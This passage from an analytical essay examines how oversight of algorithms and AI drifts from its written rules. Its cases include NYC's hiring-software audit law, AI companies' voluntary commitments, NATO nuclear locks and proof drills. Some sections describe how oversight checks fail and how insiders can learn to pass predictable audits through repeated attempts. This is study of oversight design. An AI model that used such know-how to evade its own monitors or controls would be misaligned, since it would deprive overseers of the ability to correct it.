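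Washington State's legislature passed laws in 2018 and 2022 that strengthened support for young people leaving foster care. Both went through the ordinary legislative process, and the second came with extra money. A written goal can apparently keep a system from drifting if legislators return to it.

Dedyaev found that once a system was established, the place of human judgement in it stayed the same, while its function, appeals and legal basis drifted. He doesn't emphasise the finding about human judgement, but it is his most relevant result for human review. It doesn't support the idea that human review usually decays, but it is only weak evidence against it, because his scale has just three levels: no real oversight, a person who checks the output afterwards, and a person who decides with the system's help. A clerk who cut her checks from ten minutes to one might well stay on the same level.

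By the standard above, the study's main strength is that Dedyaev examined each system more than once. He also included Los Angeles, where drift seemed likely and didn't happen. But the study doesn't hold the text fixed, since a new statute can count as drift in his scheme. He also picked each case to illustrate part of the mechanism, so we can't conclude from drift in three of the six cases that half of all welfare algorithms drift.

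The details of the coding are also hard to rely on. Dedyaev was the only coder. His list of cases contains 13 points in time, but his results have 14, and he attributes both unemployment systems to the pandemic, although Michigan launched MiDAS in 2013. These errors are a reason for caution about small differences between codes, but they don't undermine the main events, which courts and auditors recorded independently.

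### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

A larger study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 AI companies on eight voluntary commitments, on matters such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. The Biden White House secured the commitments from 15 of the companies in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

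The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business already fitted the promises better, which would mean the scores partly measure what companies would have done anyway.

This study covers every signatory, so it didn't select companies for failing. Its weakness is that a zero means only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. Companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, so a firm could protect its model weights very well, say nothing about it for security reasons, and score zero. Scores can also be too high. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that make no such content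 got full marks.

Protection of model weights had the lowest average, but the figure is uncertain. It is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in one of its tables. The six-point difference comes entirely from Palantir's score, which is 0% in one place and 100% in another. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed on 363 of 480, or about 76%. The team settled the rest by discussion.

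None of these scores can show drift, because they all describe the same date. A company at 50% in December 2024 might have slipped from 80%, which would be drift, but it might also have stayed at 50% since it signed or climbed from 20%.

For an earlier check, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), reporters asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. The magazine rated their progress on testing as good and said that more work was needed on sharing information. Wang and colleagues used published documents rather than companies' answers, so a difference between the two results could come from the method as easily as from the companies.

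Another team could repeat the 2025 scoring, since Wang and colleagues published their criteria and the reason for each score. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points. A fall of one or two indicators might only mean that the new scorer was stricter, but a fall of ten would be harder to dismiss. The team would also need to save the old documents, because companies often remove pages from their websites, and a scorer could wrongly conclude from a missing page that the company had no such safeguard.

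### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is legally binding, and researchers have measured how it works in practice more than once. Since July 2023, employers who use certain software to screen or score candidates have had to get it independently audited every year for racial and sex bias. They must notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit results on their website, but the law doesn't require the results to meet any standard.

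*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students looked for these documents at 391 employers in the law's first months and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 95% of employers for which they found no audit report were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if the software replaces human discretion or substantially assists it, for instance by counting for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their software does. An employer without an audit may be ignoring the law, giving the software too little weight to be covered, or not using any.

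Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation. They don't know how many of the 391 employers the law actually covers, so they can't calculate a compliance rate. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of those employers, but 9% if it covered 200.

A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), contains one of the few measurements of compliance at two dates. The researchers collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. They found 25 reports for 2023 and could match only 13 of them to a report for 2024. Taken at face value, nearly half of the employers and vendors who complied in the first year had stopped complying by the second, although the law stayed the same.

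This looks like drift, but there are other explanations. Some employers may have stopped using the software and so no longer needed an audit. An audit from December 2023 was not yet due for renewal when the search ended. Some new reports may have been too hard to find. The comparison also starts with organisations that had complied, so their rate could only stay at 100% or fall. A fair count would include organisations that first published in 2024, and the totals suggest that there were a few.

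Employers and auditors often posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old one. Gerchick and colleagues had to save permanent copies as they went to preserve the evidence for this comparison, and they dropped one report because it vanished before they had saved it. A researcher who started in 2025 might have found only the current audits, with no sign of the earlier ones.

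Employers must disclose when they first used the software. This requirement applies to every published audit, so the denominator is known, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date for 86% of the audits. This is a real gap between text and practice, but it is probably under-implementation rather than drift, since nothing suggests that employers used to include the date. Other audits met the law's terms but revealed little. In one case, the auditor had tested a tool on invented applicants with randomly generated scores.

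### The state comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller then reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. The department had found one problem in the bias audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

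The department relied on complaints to find violations, so the auditors also tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring software. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. This test resembles planting errors in a reviewer's queue. It is better evidence than the number of complaints, because a low number could mean either that employers are following the law or that the hotline doesn't work.

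The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. This would be drift if staff had used the workbook in 2023 and stopped by 2025. But the audit treats the two years as a single period, and nothing in DLA Piper's summary suggests that staff ever used the workbook, so under-implementation is more likely than drift. DLA Piper advises employers on complying with such laws, so it has some interest in making enforcement sound imminent. The department accepted most of the audit's recommendations, including better routing of complaints.

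The same comptroller has also audited city agencies' own use of AI twice. In the first audit, his office found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). The second came in August 2026. According to City & State (2026), the city was relying on agencies to report their own AI tools, and a city spokesperson responded that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools.

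Two audits of one city by the same auditor come close to a test of drift, but there is no fixed text to compare practice against. Agencies without standard rules in 2023 had little to drift from. The record number of tools is also ambiguous, because agencies may be using more AI or just reporting more of what they already used.

### Legal and actual independence of central banks

Economists have compared law with practice for much longer. Governments are often tempted to have the central bank lend them money or keep interest rates low before an election, so many countries make the bank legally independent. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published a study of how much this legal independence mattered in practice in 72 countries between 1950 and 1989.

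The study measured the law and the practice separately. For the law, it scored 16 features of each central bank's charter from 0 to 1, such as the length of the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and the limits on lending to the government. For practice, it counted how often the governor changed. Argentina shows why both measures are necessary. Its governors had a legal term of four years, but by custom they offered to resign when the government or even just the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

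In industrial countries, greater legal independence for the central bank went together with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had little relation to inflation, but frequent changes of governor went together with higher inflation. This suggests that charters reflected practice fairly well in industrial countries and poorly in developing ones. However, high inflation may also get governors dismissed, so the turnover figures don't prove that political control caused the inflation. Low turnover can also hide dependence, since a governor who always does what the president wants may keep the job for 20 years.

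This research meets more of the conditions than any of the AI studies. Its sample is broad and wasn't limited to failures, and its records cover four decades. But its best-known result compares countries, showing that the gap between law and practice is wider in some places than in others. To find drift, we would need to follow one country whose law stayed the same. For example, if governors with a legal term of five years served five years on average in the 1960s and two in the 1980s, practice would have moved away from the text.

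Researchers could collect similar measures for AI oversight, such as how long safety committee members stay compared with their official terms, how many months seats stay empty, and how often a committee refuses a request. These measures are crude, as turnover is for central banks, but outsiders could collect some of them without the company's help.

### Selection bias, denominators and repeated measurement

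Suppose there are 1,000 arrangements for overseeing AI and 50 of them drift. Journalists and auditors write about 25 of those 50, because drift causes harm and harm attracts attention. They write about only 10 of the 950 that hold, because oversight that works attracts less attention. Someone who studied all the published cases would find drift in 25 out of 35, or 71%, even though the true rate is 5%.

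The same bias also hides drift. In this example, 25 drifting arrangements remain unknown, and they are probably the quietest ones, where nobody has sued and no outsider can see the records. Dedyaev acknowledges that his own sources are fullest where there was a conflict. The published cases can therefore make drift look more common than it is while leaving out half of it.

The remedy is to list the oversight arrangements before looking at how they turned out. Nobody has such a list for human review in general, because organisations rarely announce how their staff check AI output. A list of safety framework commitments would be much easier to compile. Only about a dozen companies have published a framework, so a small team could extract every promise from every version and check them all on fixed dates. The White House accord of September 2026 is another good candidate, because its first deadlines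 fall on 31 December and a researcher could record from the start what each signatory has in place.

Some measurements have been repeated over time, such as the yearly counts of FBI searches under Section 702 and Anthropic's data on how people approve an agent's actions, but gaps in both make them hard to use to test for drift.

Even a modest study would narrow the range of reasonable estimates. If researchers followed 100 randomly chosen arrangements for three years and ten drifted, the true three-year rate would probably be between about 5% and 18%. That would be enough to reject both the claim that nearly all arrangements drift within three years and the claim that hardly any do.

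Repeated measurement could also test the prediction, drawn from Rasmussen's work, that people first drop the checks that are most burdensome and have the least visible benefits. If all checks declined at the same rate, the prediction would be wrong.

New York's hotline may be the easiest place to start measuring drift. State auditors could repeat their test calls in 2027 and 2029. If operators misroute 75% of calls in 2025, 20% in 2027 and 60% in 2029, and the city doesn't change its instructions after the repair, we would know that the repair worked and that practice then drifted.

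## What has slowed or reversed drift

One of the best-documented repairs of a neglected rule concerns American nuclear weapons in Europe. In the late 1950s the United States supplied nuclear bombs and warheads for its NATO allies' aircraft and missiles. The Atomic Energy Act required the weapons to stay in American possession unless war broke out. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the arrangement, and the Defense Department ran it.

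### The sentry and the locks

In late 1960 members of the committee visited more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. On one runway they reportedly found an allied aircraft ready to take off with working nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked how he would stop an unauthorized takeoff, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

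A Columbia University page on nuclear locks reproduces this account, whose author calls the exact details "hazy". Agnew told the story himself at a conference, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos*. DesPardes' *What's Inside the President's Nuclear Football* dates his visit to December 1959.

The papers of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy itself are firmer evidence. In a letter to President Kennedy, the committee (1961) called the custody system "fictional" and complained that the Defense Department had not supplied information the law required. Chet Holifield, who chaired a closed session of the committee (1962), said most of Congress believed the military was following the law, when in practice the law was "being avoided and evaded".

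This was probably drift, though it happened quickly. According to a 1965 newspaper report, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, officials had led Congress to believe that the warheads would stay under separate American lock and key unless the allies came under attack. Within months of Congress amending the act, the Defense Department had mounted warheads on some allied weapons. As Holifield pointed out, the act used "possession" but never "custody", so officials could argue that a guard on the runway was enough. Senator Wallace Bennett feared that local pressures would "gradually soften the thing" further, until there was "nothing much left but a paper".

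In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those for American forces. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a bomb from working until someone enters a numerical code, which a headquarters can keep far from the runway. With the locks in place, the rule no longer required a sentry to act. It held unless somebody released the code, so much less depended on a young sentry's nerve.

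The committee's visits also helped before most of the locks were in place. By September 1962, government inspectors had found the weapons much more secure, and the military was choosing and training the American guards more carefully.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried that a war would cut communications and the locks would leave American troops with weapons they couldn't use. The committee that had recommended the locks thought they were unnecessary on American ships, where no ally could reach the weapons.

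Installation took much longer than planned. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had estimated that the programme could be finished by August 1964 for about $23 million. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the defence secretary learned that many battlefield weapons still had no such lock. The Pentagon needed two more years to complete the installation.

Wiesner also saw that if headquarters gave the code to the American custodian in the field, control would return to what it had been before the lock was installed. A commander might release the code in a crisis and never change it afterwards, and an inspector who saw the lock in place would notice nothing wrong.

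### The dispute over the eight zeros

In a 2004 essay, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had made another lock useless by keeping the code for Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. He said the Air Force worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. Kennedy's 1962 order for NATO weapons did not cover these missiles, which stood in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that the Pentagon was still putting off a decision on locks for them in August 1963.

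The House Armed Services Committee later asked whether the claim was true. The military answered that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by quoting Air Force documents. According to a 1973 manual, crews kept the eight code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". This doesn't settle the matter, because the 1978 manual also gives a normal setting for the switches, and by then that setting was not the code. The launch checklists are better evidence, because the 1978 checklist required crews to insert an unlock code before launch and the earlier one has no such step. An official history also describes a 1977 project to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres.

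If Blair quotes these documents fairly, crews before 1977 could unlock their missiles without a code from a superior. That would be under-implementation, since the lock did not work as intended until the Air Force replaced the panels.

The Air Force replaced them because it wanted to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty, which Blair says crews had been doing all along in violation of a safety rule. It relaxed the rule openly and added a working lock to make up for the lost protection. This seems a sensible way to deal with a rule that tired people keep breaking.

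### Expiry dates

When several parties must agree before anyone can correct a departure, an expiry date can help where a lock mostly can't, because the arrangement ends unless they agree to keep it. The law the government had relied on for the NSA's bulk collection of phone records expired in June 2015, and Congress renewed it a day later in a form that ended bulk collection. The deadline was only part of the reason, since a leak had exposed the programme in 2013 and an appeals court had ruled against it in May 2015.

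Requiring periodic renewal works badly when the overseer lacks accurate information. The surveillance court renewed its phone records order roughly ten times before learning what the NSA was doing. Operators can also weaken the threat of expiry. For example, collection under Section 702 continues under existing court orders although the law has lapsed.

What expires also matters a great deal. If the benefits office's permission to use its fraud software ends every two years, a deadlock over renewal stops the software, but if the expiry date is on the rule that clerks must check each flag, the deadlock stops the checks instead. A legislature should therefore put the expiry date on the operator's power and leave the operator's duties in force. The War Powers Resolution puts its 60-day limit on the president's military operation, but presidents have weakened the limit by disputing when the 60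 days run.

### Proof drills

An overseer can ask for evidence long before a renewal is due. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that organisations regularly pick one recent decision that AI influenced and reconstruct it from their records. A regulator could request the same file during an inspection. For a flagged benefits claim, the file would have to contain:

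- the claim, the software's output, the clerk's action and any edits, all with times
- the version of the software in use that day, its main settings and who had approved them
- the information that led to the flag, and where it came from
- the person responsible, the checks made, and the reasons for any later changes to the system

Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting limit for some kinds of work, though the limit would depend on the risk. He would treat a missing record as a fault to repair and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing. The drill targets departures that people come to accept because nothing bad has happened yet.

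If one case in five lacks a usable record, a single drill that checks one file has a 20% chance of exposing the problem, while twelve monthly drills have a 93% chance. This assumes that the overseer picks the cases at random and without warning. An office that chose its own case would probably pick one with a good record, and an office with a week's warning might fix its other records before the drill.

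Bouzoukas reports no trial of his proposal, and there seems to be no direct evidence that such drills slow drift. The closest evidence comes from similar surprise tests, such as the auditors' calls to New York's hotline. Even so, planted errors are a better test of a clerk's attention than her records are, because she can approve claims unread and still leave a complete record.

### Change plans and changelogs

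Overseers have a different problem when the system they approved keeps changing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025. Manufacturers often want to update the software after a device goes on sale. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer tells the FDA in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be good enough. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but it must still apply for other significant changes.

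Agreeing on a plan for updates with the FDA in advance fills a gap in the rules before a finished update is waiting and there is pressure to approve it. How well the plan prevents drift depends largely on how it sets its limits. Suppose a device finds 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans. If the plan lets each version be one percentage point worse than the version before, the device could fall to 90% after five updates, with the FDA's permission at every step. A plan that compared each version with the original would prevent this.

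Rost rates accountability under the FDA's regime for AI devices as strong, partly because the agency can order recalls and withdraw authorisation. But he was the only rater, and he didn't assess the change plans separately. There seems to be no published evidence on how often manufacturers stay within these plans.

No outside body has to approve changes to AI companies' safety frameworks. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company needed only its own approval. Under an FDA-style plan, the old standard would have applied to Claude Opus 4 unless a regulator had agreed to the change.

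A public changelog requires much less work from a company, which only has to list what it changed. Readers can rely on it only if the list is complete, and OpenAI's was not in 2025. Even a complete list doesn't prevent a company from weakening its rules, as Anthropic showed when it publicly dropped its pause pledge. There is no good evidence that changelogs make such decisions rarer, but they do give researchers the record of changes they need to test for drift.

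### Protection for staff who report problems

Staff are the first to see what happens at work each day, which neither a change plan nor a changelog records. By Blair's account, thousands of launch crew members knew about the eight zeros. More than 35 years after the practice supposedly ended, Congress was still trying to find out whether the story was true.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. Since the act requires a company to follow its published framework, reporting that it skipped a safety test in the framework would probably be protected. An engineer whose job isn't to assess or manage these risks might have less protection for making the same report.

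It is too early to know how well laws against retaliation protect employees. OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed give different reasons for the dismissals, which shows why protection may be difficult. Such a law helps an employee if a court can establish which account is right, but by the time it does, she may have been out of work for years.

Aviation has more experience with protected reporting. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which can't punish them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. People therefore risk less by speaking up, and investigators learn about mistakes that harmed nobody.

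The number of reports can't show whether practice is getting better or worse. Blair cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 nuclear weapon incidents between 2009 and 2013, including some deliberate violations of safety rules. The count may be high because discipline was poor or because staff were careful to report small faults.

### Independent money and fixed terms

Someone has to be able to act on these reports without losing her job or her budget. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was well placed to do so because its members didn't owe their seats to the president or the Defense Department. Its consultants came from the weapons laboratories, so they could judge what was technically possible. When the Defense Department failed to supply information, the members went to see for themselves. A separate agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, then had its laboratories develop the locks.

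The committee's weakness was that it worked in secret. Although it was independent of the operator, the rest of Congress didn't necessarily know what was going on. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the committee had published nothing on the matter, but he also worried that it was failing to keep faith with colleagues who thought the old rules still applied.

Fixed terms didn't protect Argentina's central bank governors or the dismissed members of the American privacy board, because the terms depended on a government willing to respect them. Independent funding doesn't guarantee access to AI systems. METR, for example, still relies on companies' permission. No study seems to have compared how much drift evaluators find under different kinds of funding. A levy on all AI companies would at least prevent any one company from cutting off an evaluator's income, but evaluators would also need a legal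 right of entry.

### Whether more rules reduce control

All of these remedies add rules, records or offices. Frimpong argues in his governance inversion hypothesis that such additions can leave an organisation with less control over its AI systems. He distinguishes visible oversight, such as committees and policies, from the actual ability to change or stop a system, and describes four ways visible oversight could grow while that ability shrinks.

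A bank that uses AI to approve loans, for example, might split responsibility among its legal, compliance, data and technology departments, so that nobody is in charge. It might set up an ethics committee with no power over the software, or buy its models and compliance tools from suppliers whose work it can't inspect. Staff who notice a fault might wait for one another to decide, for fear of exceeding their authority.

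The phone records case fits part of this argument, since the NSA programme's many reviewers all missed the problem, but other cases count against it. The nuclear locks added a layer of procedure and gave the president more control, and recorded FBI searches for Americans fell steeply after the bureau tightened its rules. These cases may differ because the locks and the FBI's software changes altered what people could physically do, while an extra reviewer is only one more person who might notice a problem.

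Part of Frimpong's untested hypothesis is almost true by definition. He predicts inversion where formal oversight expands but authority to act does not become more concentrated, which is very close to what he means by inversion. Cause and effect would also be difficult to tell apart, because regulators tend to write the most rules for systems that are already hard to control.

A fairer test would measure how long organisations take to switch off a system in an exercise. The hypothesis would have real support if banks subject to a new rule went from taking two hours to taking two days, while similar banks outside the rule still took two hours. Frimpong recommends giving overseers a clear power of veto and negotiating stronger rights to audit suppliers, and he doesn't oppose regulation.

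### Learning to pass the audit

In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) worries instead that insiders can learn from good records and stable checks how to comply only on paper. When a government uses AI for official decisions, it needs checks that give consistent results. An official can then submit a draft decision, see why it fails, revise it and try again. A later government with worse intentions would inherit these checks and could use them to find harmful decisions that pass.

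Repeated attempts greatly increase the risk. If each draft has a 2% chance of being harmful, passing review and staying in force, the chance of this happening at least once is 18% over ten drafts and 87% over 100.

In Peterson's formal model, making checks more detailed and uniform can therefore help at first and do harm later. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Abuse succeeds if officials break the rules openly and get away with it, or find a harmful decision that passes review.

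| How uniform the checks are | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| Moderately | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Very | 8% | 30% | 36% |

In Peterson's model, making decisions easier for overseers to see and challenge always reduces the danger, so he doesn't conclude that governments should keep worse records. The added risk comes from making the pass mark easier for insiders to predict. He proposes limiting how many drafts officials can put through review, keeping reviewers separate from those who carry out decisions, and letting people challenge bad decisions quickly.

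The same reasoning applies to proof drills. If clerks learn that the overseer only asks about files that were open for less than 30 seconds, they can leave each file open for 31 seconds. The overseer could publish which records the office must keep but vary the cases she picks and the questions she asks about them. This is still theory, because Peterson's results follow from his assumptions and he has no data on how officials behave.

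Frimpong and Peterson also disagree about shared authority. Frimpong fears that nobody will be able to stop a bad system when many people share responsibility for it. Peterson sees some protection in a traditional bureaucracy, where a leader who wants to abuse power has to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. An organisation can address both concerns by making a system easier to stop than to start. The benefits office could let any senior clerk switch off the fraud software, but require three people from different departments to agree before anyone switches it back on or uses it for something new.
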